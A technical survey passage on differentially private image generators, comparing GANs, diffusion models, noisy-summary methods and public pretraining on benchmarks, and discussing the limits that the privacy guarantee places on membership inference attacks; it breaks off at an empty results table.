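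The choice of noise strengths matters most at small privacy budgets. Heavy noise leaves only an image's coarse structure visible, so training with it teaches the network overall shapes. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, a setting with more heavy noise gave 84.4% accuracy, while one with less gave 49.2%. The setting with less heavy noise was better at ε = 1 and ε = 10.

Dockhorn and colleagues generated images from each trained network in two ways, one tuned for FID and one for accuracy:

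| ε | Generation tuned for | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | FID | 61.9 | 71.9% | 78.4 | 57.0% |
| 0.2 | Accuracy | 104 | 86.3% | 128 | 72.3% |
| 1 | FID | 23.4 | 93.4% | 37.8 | 73.6% |
| 1 | Accuracy | 35.5 | 95.3% | 51.4 | 79.4% |
| 10 | FID | 5.0 | 97.3% | 18.6 | 84.9% |
| 10 | Accuracy | 6.7 | 98.1% | 19.1 | 86.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10, both versions beat the 79.5% accuracy of Bie and colleagues' non-private GAN, and the better FID is close to that GAN's 16.5. The two groups used different classifiers, but Gong and colleagues got similar results for DPDM in their benchmark, with 85.6% accuracy and an FID of 17.1. Changing the kind of generator can therefore raise accuracy by more than privacy lowers it. DPDM's images are also far more varied than DPGAN's, with a recall of 0.38 versus 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST.

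At ε = 1, DPDM is not reliably better than a GAN. In Gong and colleagues' tests on five datasets, it beat DPGAN on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but trailed by 2.6 to 3.4 points on MNIST, CelebA and Camelyon. This may be because more of DPDM's parameters receive noise. DPDM is also slower to train, taking 20.5 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.25 for DPGAN.

### Matching a noisy summary

Harder, Adamczewski and Park (2020), in *DP-MERF*, avoid DP-SGD altogether. They reduce the private dataset to one list of numbers, add noise to that list once, and train a generator to produce images with the same summary. For an image x, written as a list of pixel values, the method computes D features from random vectors ω_j:

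$$\varphi_j(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\cos(\omega_j \cdot x), \qquad \varphi_{j+D/2}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\sin(\omega_j \cdot x), \qquad j = 1, \dots, D/2$$

The squared sine and cosine of an angle add up to one, so every image's feature vector has a length of exactly 1 and needs no clipping. DP-MERF averages these vectors over the m private images and adds noise to get $\tilde{\mu}_P$. The generator then learns to minimise

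$$\|\tilde{\mu}_P - \mu_Q\|_2^2$$

where $\mu_Q$ is the average feature vector of its own images. Without noise, this quantity approximates the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. For labelled images, DP-MERF keeps a separate part of the summary for each class.

The generator can train on the noisy summary for any number of steps without further privacy loss, because this is post-processing. Adding noise to the MMD at every training step would cause a large privacy loss, as *Hermite Polynomial Features for Private Data Generation* (2021) points out.

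Replacing one of the m private images changes the average feature vector by at most 2/m, so large datasets need little noise. With 60,000 images, 10,000 features and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise vector has a length of about 0.016 at ε = 1 and 0.08 at ε = 0.2, while each image's feature vector has a length of 1. The noise matters more when the summary is split by class. With ten equal classes, each class's part has a length of at most 0.1, close to the length of its noise at ε = 0.2. But most of this noise points in directions that no change to the generated images could match, so it has little effect on what the generator learns.

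On tabular data, dataset size can greatly affect how much accuracy is lost to privacy noise. Harder and colleagues trained classifiers on generated records and measured the area under the ROC curve. On an income table with 22,561 records, the area was 0.650 at ε = 1 and 0.653 without noise. On a medical table with only 753 records, it was 0.545 at ε = 1 and 0.896 without noise.

A larger privacy budget helps DP-MERF only up to a point. Harder and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average difference between their noisy loss and the squared MMD, estimated from the same images. In slightly simplified form, the limit is

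$$\underbrace{L^2 + 4L}_{\text{privacy noise}} + \underbrace{8\sqrt{2\pi / D}}_{\text{limited number of features}}$$

where L is the typical length of the noise vector. With the numbers used above, the first part falls from about 0.33 at ε = 0.2 to 0.065 at ε = 1, while the second stays at 0.20 however large the budget is. Using more features would reduce the second part but increase the first. The bound limits the error in the loss and does not directly predict image quality. Cao, Bie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Generate Me*, observe that such generators mostly learn a typical image for each class.

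Jiang, Sun and Yu (2023) developed DP-Kernel in *Functional Renyi Differential Privacy for Generative Modeling*. It also uses MMD but adds noise to the loss function instead of to a fixed list of features. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, DP-Kernel reached 71.2% and DP-MERF 70.6%, the highest scores that Gong and colleagues found at that budget. DP-Kernel scored 68.4% at ε = 1 and 70.0% at ε = 10, so a budget fifty times larger did not improve its score. Dockhorn and colleagues found the same pattern with PEARL, which also matches a noisy summary and scored 68.0%, 68.3% and 64.9% at the three budgets.

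Whether these methods beat diffusion models at ε = 0.2 is less certain. Dockhorn and colleagues reported 72.3% accuracy for DPDM at that budget when they tuned image generation for accuracy, and 57.0% when they tuned it for FID. The benchmark uses different classifiers and a smaller δ, so we cannot tell which method is best by comparing its scores with these.

A method that adds noise only once, to a summary of the data, can still perform poorly at small privacy budgets. DP-NTK, which matches averages of a neural network's gradients, reaches 50.0% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 and 91.3% at ε = 10. *Differentially Private Neural Tangent Kernels for Privacy-Preserving Data Generation* (2023) shows that the extra loss from privacy shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of images, while the known bounds for the method's non-private error shrink no faster than 1/√m. Privacy should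 therefore make little difference with enough images, but the benchmark's 55,000 digits were evidently too few at ε = 1.

Cao and colleagues' DP-Sinkhorn has no discriminator either, but it adds noise throughout training. At each step it matches a batch of generated images to a batch of real ones so as to keep a distance based on pixel differences small. It then computes how each generated image should change to reduce that distance, clips this gradient and adds noise to it, as GS-WGAN does with the gradient from its discriminator. Its training converged reliably when the learning rate was low enough, whereas GS-WGAN failed when the rate was too high or too low.

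DP-Sinkhorn trains stably but still produces poor images. A convolutional classifier trained on its Fashion-MNIST images reached 71.1% accuracy at ε = 10 and 73.3% when the generator was trained without noise, compared with 90.8% for a classifier trained on real images. Removing the privacy noise would therefore recover only about a ninth of the lost accuracy. DP-Sinkhorn's pixel-by-pixel comparison of images is probably too crude. Like diffusion models, it has no discriminator, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why diffusion models do well.

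### Learning from summaries before images

DPDM makes good use of a large budget, while noisy summaries remain useful at a small one. DP-FETA and FETA-Pro combine the two by training a diffusion model on summaries first. DP-FETA uses only noisy average images, and FETA-Pro adds a second kind of summary:

1. Draw a random group of private images from one class, limit the length of each image's pixel vector, average them and add noise. Repeat this to build a small set of blurred "central images".
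2. Train the diffusion model on the central images.
3. Compute the average of DP-MERF's cosine and sine features for each class, and add noise. Gong and colleagues call these frequency features.
4. Train a separate generator to match the noisy features, then train the diffusion model on that generator's images.
5. Train the diffusion model on the private images with DP-SGD.

The first, third and fifth steps use the privacy budget, and the other two are post-processing. Results were generally best when the central images got the smallest share of the budget and DP-SGD the largest. On MNIST at ε = 1, giving too much to the summaries lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. A data holder would have to tune the split for each new dataset, which would use some privacy, as tuning usually does.

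The method needs the separate generator because the noisy features describe clean images, while a diffusion model works with images at many noise levels. When Gong and colleagues trained the diffusion model on the features directly, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 fell to 90.6%. In the same setting, each kind of summary lowered FID on its own, from 36.1 with neither to 13.7 with central images and 9.8 with frequency features. Using both lowered it to 8.0. On CIFAR-10, the summary stages together added about six minutes to 20.5 hours of training.

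The table gives accuracy, with FID in brackets, from the same series of tests.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 10 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | 92.4% (57.0) | 92.7% (30.3) | 71.8% (74.8) | 70.3% (76.9) | 26.2% (187.5) | 30.5% (138.7) |
| DP-MERF | 80.3% (113.7) | 81.3% (106.3) | 62.2% (66.3) | 62.2% (106.4) | 27.2% (203.9) | 29.0% (214.1) |
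| DP-Kernel | 94.0% (33.7) | 93.6% (38.9) | 68.4% (63.4) | 70.0% (74.2) | 26.4% (184.8) | 25.1% (161.4) |
| DPDM | 89.2% (36.1) | 97.7% (4.4) | 76.4% (28.8) | 85.6% (17.1) | 28.9% (206.4) | 36.8% (110.1) |
| DP-FETA | 95.6% (13.7) | 98.1% (3.4) | 81.7% (31.4) | 87.3% (13.3) | 35.1% (139.8) | 43.3% (95.3) |
| FETA-Pro | 97.3% (8.0) | 98.6% (2.5) | 83.4% (27.8) | 88.1% (11.6) | 37.9% (120.4) | 47.0% (69.0) |

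On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the summaries help more at the smaller budget. FETA-Pro is 8.1 and 7.0 points more accurate than DPDM at ε = 1, but only 0.9 and 2.5 points more accurate at ε = 10. On CIFAR-10 the gain is 9.0 points at ε = 1 and 10.2 at ε = 10, probably because DPDM still has much more room to improve there. The effect on Fashion-MNIST's FID at ε = 1 is unclear, because *From Easy to Hard++* gives DPDM's score as 28.8 in a table and 53.5 in the text.

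Gong and colleagues also trained FETA-Pro without noise, which separates the accuracy loss due to the generator from the loss due to privacy. The next table compares these losses, in percentage points, with those of Bie and colleagues' GANs.

| Dataset | ε | Generator loss, GAN | Generator loss, FETA-Pro | Privacy loss, GAN | Privacy loss, FETA-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
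| MNIST | 1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 13.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 13.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 7.6 |

FETA-Pro loses less from both causes in every case. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10, it loses 6.4 points in total, compared with 17.8 for the GAN. Most of that improvement comes from the better generator, whose accuracy without noise is 91.0%. The two groups used different classifiers, so small differences in the table mean little. As with GANs, the split between the two causes depends on the quality of the non-private model.

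On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, FETA-Pro still falls 46.1 points short of training on real images. Gong and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 result without noise, so the share of this gap due to privacy is unknown.

### When only a classifier is needed

Dockhorn and colleagues compared two ways to get a private classifier. The first is to train it on the real images with DP-SGD. The second is to train DPDM with DP-SGD, generate 60,000 images and train an ordinary classifier on them. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the first method, then the second.

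| Dataset | ε | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 83.8% / 81.0% | 82.0% / 81.7% | 69.9% / 86.3% |
| MNIST | 1 | 89.1% / 86.7% | 89.6% / 91.6% | 88.2% / 95.3% |
| MNIST | 10 | 91.6% / 90.8% | 92.9% / 94.8% | 96.4% / 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 74.8% / 70.4% | 73.9% / 71.3% | 59.5% / 72.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 79.6% / 76.3% | 79.6% / 76.9% | 70.5% / 79.4% |
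| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 83.3% / 81.1% | 83.9% / 83.0% | 77.1% / 86.2% |

Convolutional networks trained on DPDM's images are more accurate than directly trained ones in every comparison, by up to 12.8 points on Fashion-MNIST and 16.4 on MNIST. But a data holder who needs one classifier can choose whichever type works best. On Fashion-MNIST, the best direct classifier is 2.5 points ahead of DPDM at ε = 0.2, about level at ε = 1 and 2.3 points behind at ε = 10. On MNIST, DPDM's images give the best result at all three budgets.

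Training a classifier on images from a private generator is itself a way to make a private classifier. The best possible private classifier is therefore at least as good as one trained on such images. Where direct private training did worse, a better training method could at least have closed the gap.

On CIFAR-10, training a classifier directly with DP-SGD gives much higher accuracy than training one on private synthetic images. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a large classifier this way and reached 81.4% at ε = 8 without public images. They used very large batches and averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping. This averaging inspired DPDM's noise multiplicity. A classifier trained on FETA-Pro's images reaches only 47.0%, even with the larger privacy budget of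 ε = 10. Direct training is therefore the better choice for somebody who needs only a CIFAR-10 classifier.

A third option is to release a small set of artificial training examples. PSG, which Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz introduced in 2022, adjusts the pixels of 20 images per class until they affect a classifier's training in nearly the same way as the private images do. It measures the private images' effect with clipped and noisy gradients, and it needs no realistic image generator. Its accuracy of 95.6% on MNIST at ε = 10 is slightly below the 96.4% of Dockhorn and colleagues' direct classifier and the 98.1% from DPDM's images, although the classifiers were not identical. Recipients can quickly train their own classifiers on the set, but 200 images made for one classification task are of little use for finding errors in the data or adding new labels.

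## How much of the gap do public images close?

On CIFAR-10, public images close about three quarters of the gap between a private diffusion model and real images. In the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, classifiers trained on the model's images reach 36.8% accuracy at ε = 10 if the model learns only from the private images, and 78.4% if it first trains on well-chosen public photographs. Classifiers trained on real images reach 93.1%. The gain is much smaller on most other datasets. Critics also dispute what the CIFAR-10 result proves, because the public photographs show the same ten kinds of object.

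The public images usually come from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled web photographs in 1,000 categories. Training on them needs no clipping or noise and adds nothing to ε, because the privacy guarantee covers only the private images. Ponomareva and colleagues call knowledge from public data "almost essential" at present, especially for complex images.

### Pretraining, then private fine-tuning

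PDP-Diffusion trains a diffusion model on all of ImageNet, then on the private images with DP-SGD. The model has already learned to remove noise from photographs in general, so it needs fewer noisy updates in the private stage. Labels also matter in the first stage. When Gong and colleagues pretrained a similar model without them, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 34.4 points.

DP-LDM and DP-LoRA also reduce the number of parameters that receive noise. Both use latent diffusion, in which a pretrained network compresses each image and the diffusion model works on the compressed version. DP-LDM fine-tunes only the part that represents the class label and the attention layers, which relate different parts of the image to each other and to the label. DP-LoRA keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

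$$W' = W + AB$$

If W is an m × h matrix, A is m × r and B is r × h, with r much smaller than m and h. For a 320 × 320 matrix and r = 4, the correction has 2,560 parameters instead of 102,400, so the noise vector can be about six times shorter at the same ε.

PrivImage pretrains only on the ImageNet categories that most resemble the private images. A classifier trained on public images predicts which categories each private image resembles. PrivImage adds up the predictions, adds noise to the totals, and keeps the highest-scoring categories. This selection uses a little of the privacy budget. For CIFAR-10, it keeps 50 of the 1,000 categories. In a separate test, pretraining on those 50 gave 78.9% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for all of ImageNet and 53.8% for 50 random categories, so similar content helped more than a larger number of images.

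### Using a public model without retraining it

Other methods use the public network without changing it. DP-MERF trains a generator to match a noisy summary of the private images, and Harder and colleagues later improved it by taking the summary's features from a pretrained network. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) lists the improved version's FID on CIFAR-10 as 29.1 at ε = 10, whereas the original DP-MERF scored 214.1 in the benchmark. FID also compares averages of features from a pretrained network, so it may overstate the image quality of a method that trains on such averages.

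Dongjie Chen and colleagues (2022) search, for each private image, for the input z from which a public generator produces the closest match. They then train a small private GAN on these inputs instead of on pixels, and the public generator turns the private GAN's output into images. The private GAN has far fewer parameters to learn, but the results can contain only what the public generator can produce.

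Private Evolution does no training at all. It needs a generator that can do two things, as *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) explains: produce random images, and produce variations of a given image. The method works in rounds:

1. Generate a batch of random images.
2. Let each private image vote for the generated image closest to it, measured by features from a pretrained network.
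3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts.
4. Use the noisy counts to select images, generate variations of them, and return to the second step.

Each private image has one vote per round, so adding or removing it changes only one generated image's vote count, by one. The noise has one value per generated image, regardless of the generator's size.

Cheng and colleagues use both private and public data to make each image. Their sampler draws a random group of private images and, in the early denoising steps, moves pure noise towards a clipped average of them. The noise that a diffusion sampler already adds at every step provides the privacy. A denoiser trained on ImageNet then finishes the image, which counts as post-processing.

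On CIFAR-10 this method reached an FID of 27.1 with ε at most 11.4. One setting with ε no higher than 0.3 still reached 30.4, so most of the image quality probably comes from the public denoiser. Cheng and colleagues measure usefulness by FID alone, so they don't show whether the images would train a good classifier.

### Results by dataset

The table gives the benchmark's downstream accuracy at ε = 10. DPDM, the diffusion model without public images, is the right baseline for PDP-Diffusion and PrivImage because both become DPDM without pretraining. DP-LoRA and Private Evolution differ from DPDM in other ways as well.

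| Dataset | DPDM | PDP-Diffusion | PrivImage | DP-LoRA | Private Evolution | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 32.7% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.6% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 75.3% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.4% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 33.2% | 24.9% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 91.8% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 74.2% | 97.7% |
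| EuroSAT (satellite) | 72.8% | 73.8% | 71.0% | 83.6% | 36.8% | 97.5% |
| Camelyon (tissue) | 79.5% | 84.8% | 82.9% | 87.0% | 64.9% | 87.7% |

On CIFAR-10, PrivImage has the highest accuracy and an FID of 13.1, while Private Evolution has the best FID, 9.2. Public images also restore the variety that private training loses. Recall, which measures this variety, is 0.04 for DPDM, which uses no public images, compared with 0.63 for PrivImage and 0.54 for Private Evolution.

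Private Evolution's 32.7% on MNIST is far below the 92.7% of DPGAN, which uses no public images. Voting selects among the generator's images but does not change the generator, and a generator of colour photographs rarely produces a clear handwritten digit. If none of the candidates looks like a 7, the votes of the real 7s go to the nearest candidates. Noise is not the main problem, since accuracy is only 4.8 points lower at ε = 1. Fine-tuning avoids this failure because it changes the generator, but on MNIST it does no better with ImageNet than without.

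Pretraining helps more at higher resolution. On 64 × 64 pixel CelebA faces, PDP-Diffusion reached 92.7% and DPDM 78.7%, a difference of 14 points, compared with about two points at 32 × 32.

### Why GANs gain so little

Pretraining on ImageNet made DPGAN slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues tested several methods at ε = 10 with different public images:

| Method | Type | No public images | All of ImageNet | 50 random categories | 50 matching categories |
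|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | GAN | 30.5% | 28.1% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| DP-MERF | Noisy summary | 29.0% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| DP-Kernel | Noisy summary | 25.1% | 24.0% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| DP-FETA | Diffusion | 43.3% | 61.4% | 49.2% | 62.2% |
| PDP-Diffusion | Diffusion | 36.8% | 70.1% | 53.8% | 78.9% |

(The text of the benchmark puts DP-Kernel's loss from pretraining at 8.2 points, but its tables give 1.1.)

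Gong and colleagues explain that GANs are worse at learning the public images, so they have less to carry over to private training. The way GANs train is probably another reason. A diffusion model has the same task in both stages, whereas a GAN's discriminator first learns to tell ImageNet photographs from the generator's imitations, then has to use noisy gradients to learn to tell the private images from imitations. The generator can also lose what it learned from the public images, much as Bie and colleagues' working GAN deteriorated under private training. More discriminator steps helped in that case and might preserve some of the benefit of pretraining, but the benchmark's comparison doesn't test this because it varies only the public images.

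Pretraining can also conflict with other improvements. DP-FETA first trains on noisy average images, which helps when the model has not been pretrained. After pretraining on all of ImageNet, however, it scored 8.7 points below PDP-Diffusion, which goes straight from pretraining to the private images. The blurred averages seem to damage what the model has already learned. *From Easy to Hard++* gives the same explanation for why pretraining can make FETA-Pro worse.

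### Fine-tuning a very large model

Private fine-tuning can work very badly on Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model with about a billion parameters, some 260 times as many as the benchmark's diffusion models. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied DP-LoRA to all its attention layers at ε = 10 and got 13.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely above guessing. Applying it to all but the middle ones raised accuracy to 69.7%. Finding such a fix by trial and error would use up privacy budget.

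DP-SAPF automatically chooses which weight matrices to fine-tune. It computes every private image's gradient for all the candidate matrices, clips and averages these gradients, and adds noise once. It then fine-tunes only the matrices with the largest noisy gradients, since noise easily obscures small ones. This selection accounts for about 0.2% of the total privacy loss at ε = 10 on CelebA, and 13% at ε = 1.

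On CIFAR-10, DP-SAPF reached 74.6% accuracy with an FID of 26.6 (another table in the paper gives 24.6). Choosing at random which matrices to train gave 16.2% accuracy, so the choice clearly matters. But DP-LoRA came close with a simple fixed rule, training only the query matrices, which link the image to the text. It reached 72.0% with an FID of 25.4, between the two figures reported for DP-SAPF. The much smaller PrivImage model still has the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy, so a larger public model is not always better.

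### Does ImageNet make CIFAR-10 too easy?

*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) objects that this kind of test hardly measures private learning. Every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet, and both datasets consist of web photographs. A model pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes, so the private stage mainly adapts it to small, blurry pictures. For medical scans and other sensitive images, the web may have no similar images to pretrain on.

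CLIP, a public model that links images to text, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without any training on the dataset, which amounts to ε = 0. A benchmark that a model can nearly solve without the private data cannot measure how well a method learns from private data.

The DP-SAPF experiments provide the same check for generators, because Gong and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion before training it on any private images. The table gives downstream accuracy.

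| Training on private images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Camelyon | OCTMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 89.6% | 61.1% | 25.0% |
| DP-SAPF, ε = 10 | 74.6% | 90.2% | 79.9% | 46.2% |
| DP-SAPF without noise | 76.9% | 93.4% | 81.2% | 50.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the public model alone beats the 47.0% scored by FETA-Pro, the best generator without public images. Private training adds 12 points on CIFAR-10 and less than one on CelebA, so the public model accounts for most of both scores. Private training still makes the faces look much more like the real ones, lowering FID from 110.0 to 23.6. On the retinal scans, the public model does no better than guessing among the four classes.

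The overlap between public and private images varies widely across papers. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) treats 30,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and other CIFAR-10 images as private. *StraightDP* (2026) transfers between MNIST digits and handwritten Japanese characters, which have no symbols in common. The second design is a much better test of whether a model can learn something new, though both datasets show pale strokes on a dark background.

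Some researchers reply to the objection that they use CIFAR-10 only to illustrate a general method, and Tramèr and colleagues accept this reply. Gong and colleagues defend their evaluation of DP-SAPF by saying that they compare all methods on the same public model and repeat the comparison on four such models. This makes the ranking of methods fair, but it cannot show how much any of them would gain on images unlike the public ones. The best evidence on that comes from medical and satellite images.

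### Medical and satellite images

On Camelyon's tissue images, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the 87.7% achieved with real images. ImageNet has no category for tumour tissue, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps how to draw edges and textures. Public images can therefore help even when they show different subjects from the private ones, although the gap here was only about eight points.

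On EuroSAT's satellite images, pretraining the same model made its pictures far more realistic, improving FID from 168.8 to 24.2, but raised the accuracy of land-type classification by only one point. DP-LoRA reached a much higher accuracy of 83.6%. It also works on compressed images and trains fewer parameters, either of which may explain the difference, so the gain cannot be credited to public images alone.

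Other results on specialised images are much worse. In *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a public text-to-image model with DP-SGD at ε = 10 and got 35.5% accuracy on EuroSAT and 14.1% on blood cells. But they used the smallest possible LoRA corrections (r = 1), which limit accuracy even with little noise. Their own method, which offers a different kind of guarantee, reached only 46.4% and 30.2% at its loosest setting, where it came close to the noise-free result.

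Results on the retinal scans also suggest that noise is not always the main obstacle. Removing it from DP-SAPF raises accuracy by only 4.1 points, to 50.3%. Gong and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a mismatch between the scans and the public model's training images. A version of Stable Diffusion adapted to medical images produced more realistic scans than the general model before private training (FID of 128.1 against 239.3), but its accuracy after private training was slightly lower, at 43.4%.

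Results from private classifiers give some support to public pretraining in medicine. Tramèr and colleagues cite later work in which private classifiers pretrained on large photo collections came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays. They note that this work did not train a private classifier from scratch for comparison, so the benefit of the photographs is unknown. They also cite a public model that, without fine-tuning, classified only 59.6% of PCam images correctly, barely above chance. They describe PCam as skin lesions, but it contains lymph-node tissue, like Camelyon. Stable Diffusion's 61.1% on Camelyon without private training is similarly weak.

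### When public images are private too

Tramèr and colleagues object mainly that fine-tuning with DP-SGD protects the private images but does not limit what the model reveals about people in the public images used for pretraining. A generator fine-tuned on a hospital's scans with ε = 1 could still reproduce somebody's holiday photograph from the pretraining data.

Putting a picture online does not imply consent to every use of it. People post photographs for a particular audience or upload pictures of others without asking, and badly secured surveillance cameras broadcast on the open web. ImageNet itself contains pictures of children and nudity. Tramèr and colleagues describe a man whose phone number the language model GPT-2 had memorised from a document he sent to the government. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and called the result private, the model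 could still output his number.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do further harm with information that is already online, by spreading widely what was once hard to find. They also worry that calling such models "private" will make people distrust differential privacy where it does cover everybody, as in a census. They suggest pretraining on curated data or on data whose owners have consented, but it is unclear whether these smaller collections would help as much.

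Researchers do not apply a consistent standard for which public images are acceptable. Gong and colleagues excluded LAION, a huge collection of web images, from their benchmark because of privacy and copyright concerns. Yet DP-SAPF starts from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION images.

A data holder without the hardware to run very large models may have to send its private images to an outside company. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but it does not stop that company from looking at the images. Private Evolution largely avoids this problem because the voting can take place on the data holder's own computers and the outside generator receives only synthetic images.

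## What does the guarantee prevent when a generator is attacked?

The guarantee limits how well any attacker can tell whether a particular image was in the training set. The limit is meaningful at ε = 1 but provides almost no protection at ε = 10. Known attacks are far less successful than the limit at ε = 10 allows. On MNIST, a standard attack on private GANs trained with ε = 10 does barely better than guessing.

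Researchers call this kind of attack membership inference. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a generator only on scans of cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the training set learns that the person had cancer.

### What an ordinary GAN reveals

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership inference attacks on generators and tested them on faces, CIFAR-10 and medical images of the eye. The attacks exploit overfitting. A discriminator tends to score images it has seen many times as more real than new images from the same source. An attacker who has the discriminator can therefore score a pool of images and pick the highest-scoring ones as the likely training images.

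*PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) repeated this attack on GANs trained on a tenth of each dataset. The attacker had the whole dataset and knew what fraction the GAN had used. The images the attacker picked were training images 46.7% of the time for MNIST, 52.7% for Fashion-MNIST and 72.3% for CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing.

A data holder who releases only the generator withholds the scores that this attack needs. But Hilprecht and colleagues (2019) designed an attack that uses only generated images, counting how many of a large sample are close to the image being tested. This works only slightly better than guessing for single images, but it works better when the attacker has two sets of images and must identify which one the GAN was trained on. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, the attacker identified the correct set 79% of the time on MNIST, 75% on Fashion-MNIST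 and 62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for guessing.

These GANs trained on few images for 500 passes, which favours the attacker. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the discriminator attack became more accurate with more passes. *GAN-Leaks* (2020), which classified known attacks by the attacker's access, found that smaller training sets were easier to attack. With a fixed number of training steps, doubling the number of images halves how often each one enters a batch, so the network has less opportunity to memorise it. Small training sets are therefore the most exposed without a guarantee, and private training also reduces accuracy the most on them.

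More recently, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, clustered the output of six generators of tabular data and measured the distance from each cluster's most central record to the nearest real record. They interpret small distances as leakage of membership. But a synthetic record can be close to a real one simply because both are typical, and every generator trained on the full table, so there were no unused real records for comparison.

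On one table of telephone customers, the median distance was smaller for PATE-GAN, which is meant to be private, than for a non-private autoencoder (0.038 against 0.134). The paper's summary puts the share of central records within 0.1 of a real one below 10% for the private generators, but by its own distances the share was at least 90% for PrivBayes on census data.

### The limit on an attacker

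The definition of differential privacy leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let d be a dataset that contains the image and d′ the same dataset without it. Whatever method the attacker uses, there is some set S of training results for which the answer is "member". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a result in S when the image was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same probability when it was not. The definition then gives

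$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying it to the results outside S, with d and d′ exchanged, gives a second limit:

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

If we ignore δ, the two limits meet where the false positive rate is 1/(1 + e^ε) and the true positive rate is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An attacker who starts from even odds reaches the highest possible accuracy at that point, also e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The largest possible area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the area under the two straight-line limits, which has the same value.

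| Highest value that the guarantee allows | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from even odds | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| AUC | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| TPR when the FPR is 1% | 2.7% | 99.996% |
| TPR when the FPR is 0.001% | 0.003% | 22% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to identify almost every member at the same error rate. This weaker guarantee meaningfully limits only attackers who must keep false accusations to a few per 100,000 non-members.

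The limits cover every attack on the generator or its images, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and they don't depend on the size of the training set. But they are weaker for groups of images. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that test whether a whole set of images, such as several photographs from one phone, was in the training data. With ε = 1 per image, ten photographs from the same person have a combined ε of 10, so the right-hand column of the table applies.

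Padariya and colleagues also list property inference, in which the attacker tries to learn something about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because removing one patient hardly changes that share and a useful generator has to reproduce it.

### Attacking private GANs and diffusion models

Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, tested how much of this theoretical risk an actual attack can exploit. They trained Bie and colleagues' DPGAN, with both fixed and adaptive schedules for n_D, and a smaller version of DPDM, the diffusion model trained with DP-SGD. The attack had three stages:

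1. Split MNIST into two halves. Train the target model on part of one half and keep the rest of that half as non-members.
2. Train 20 "shadow models" of the same kind on different random parts of the other half. The attacker knows which images each of these used.
3. Compute a score for every image under the shadow models, learn how the scores of members and non-members differ, and apply the result to the target.

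For a GAN, the score is the discriminator's raw output for the image. For a diffusion model, it is the network's error in removing noise from the image, and this error tends to be smaller for training images. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| ε | Limit on AUC | GAN, fixed n_D: AUC | FID | GAN, adaptive n_D: AUC | FID | Diffusion: AUC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
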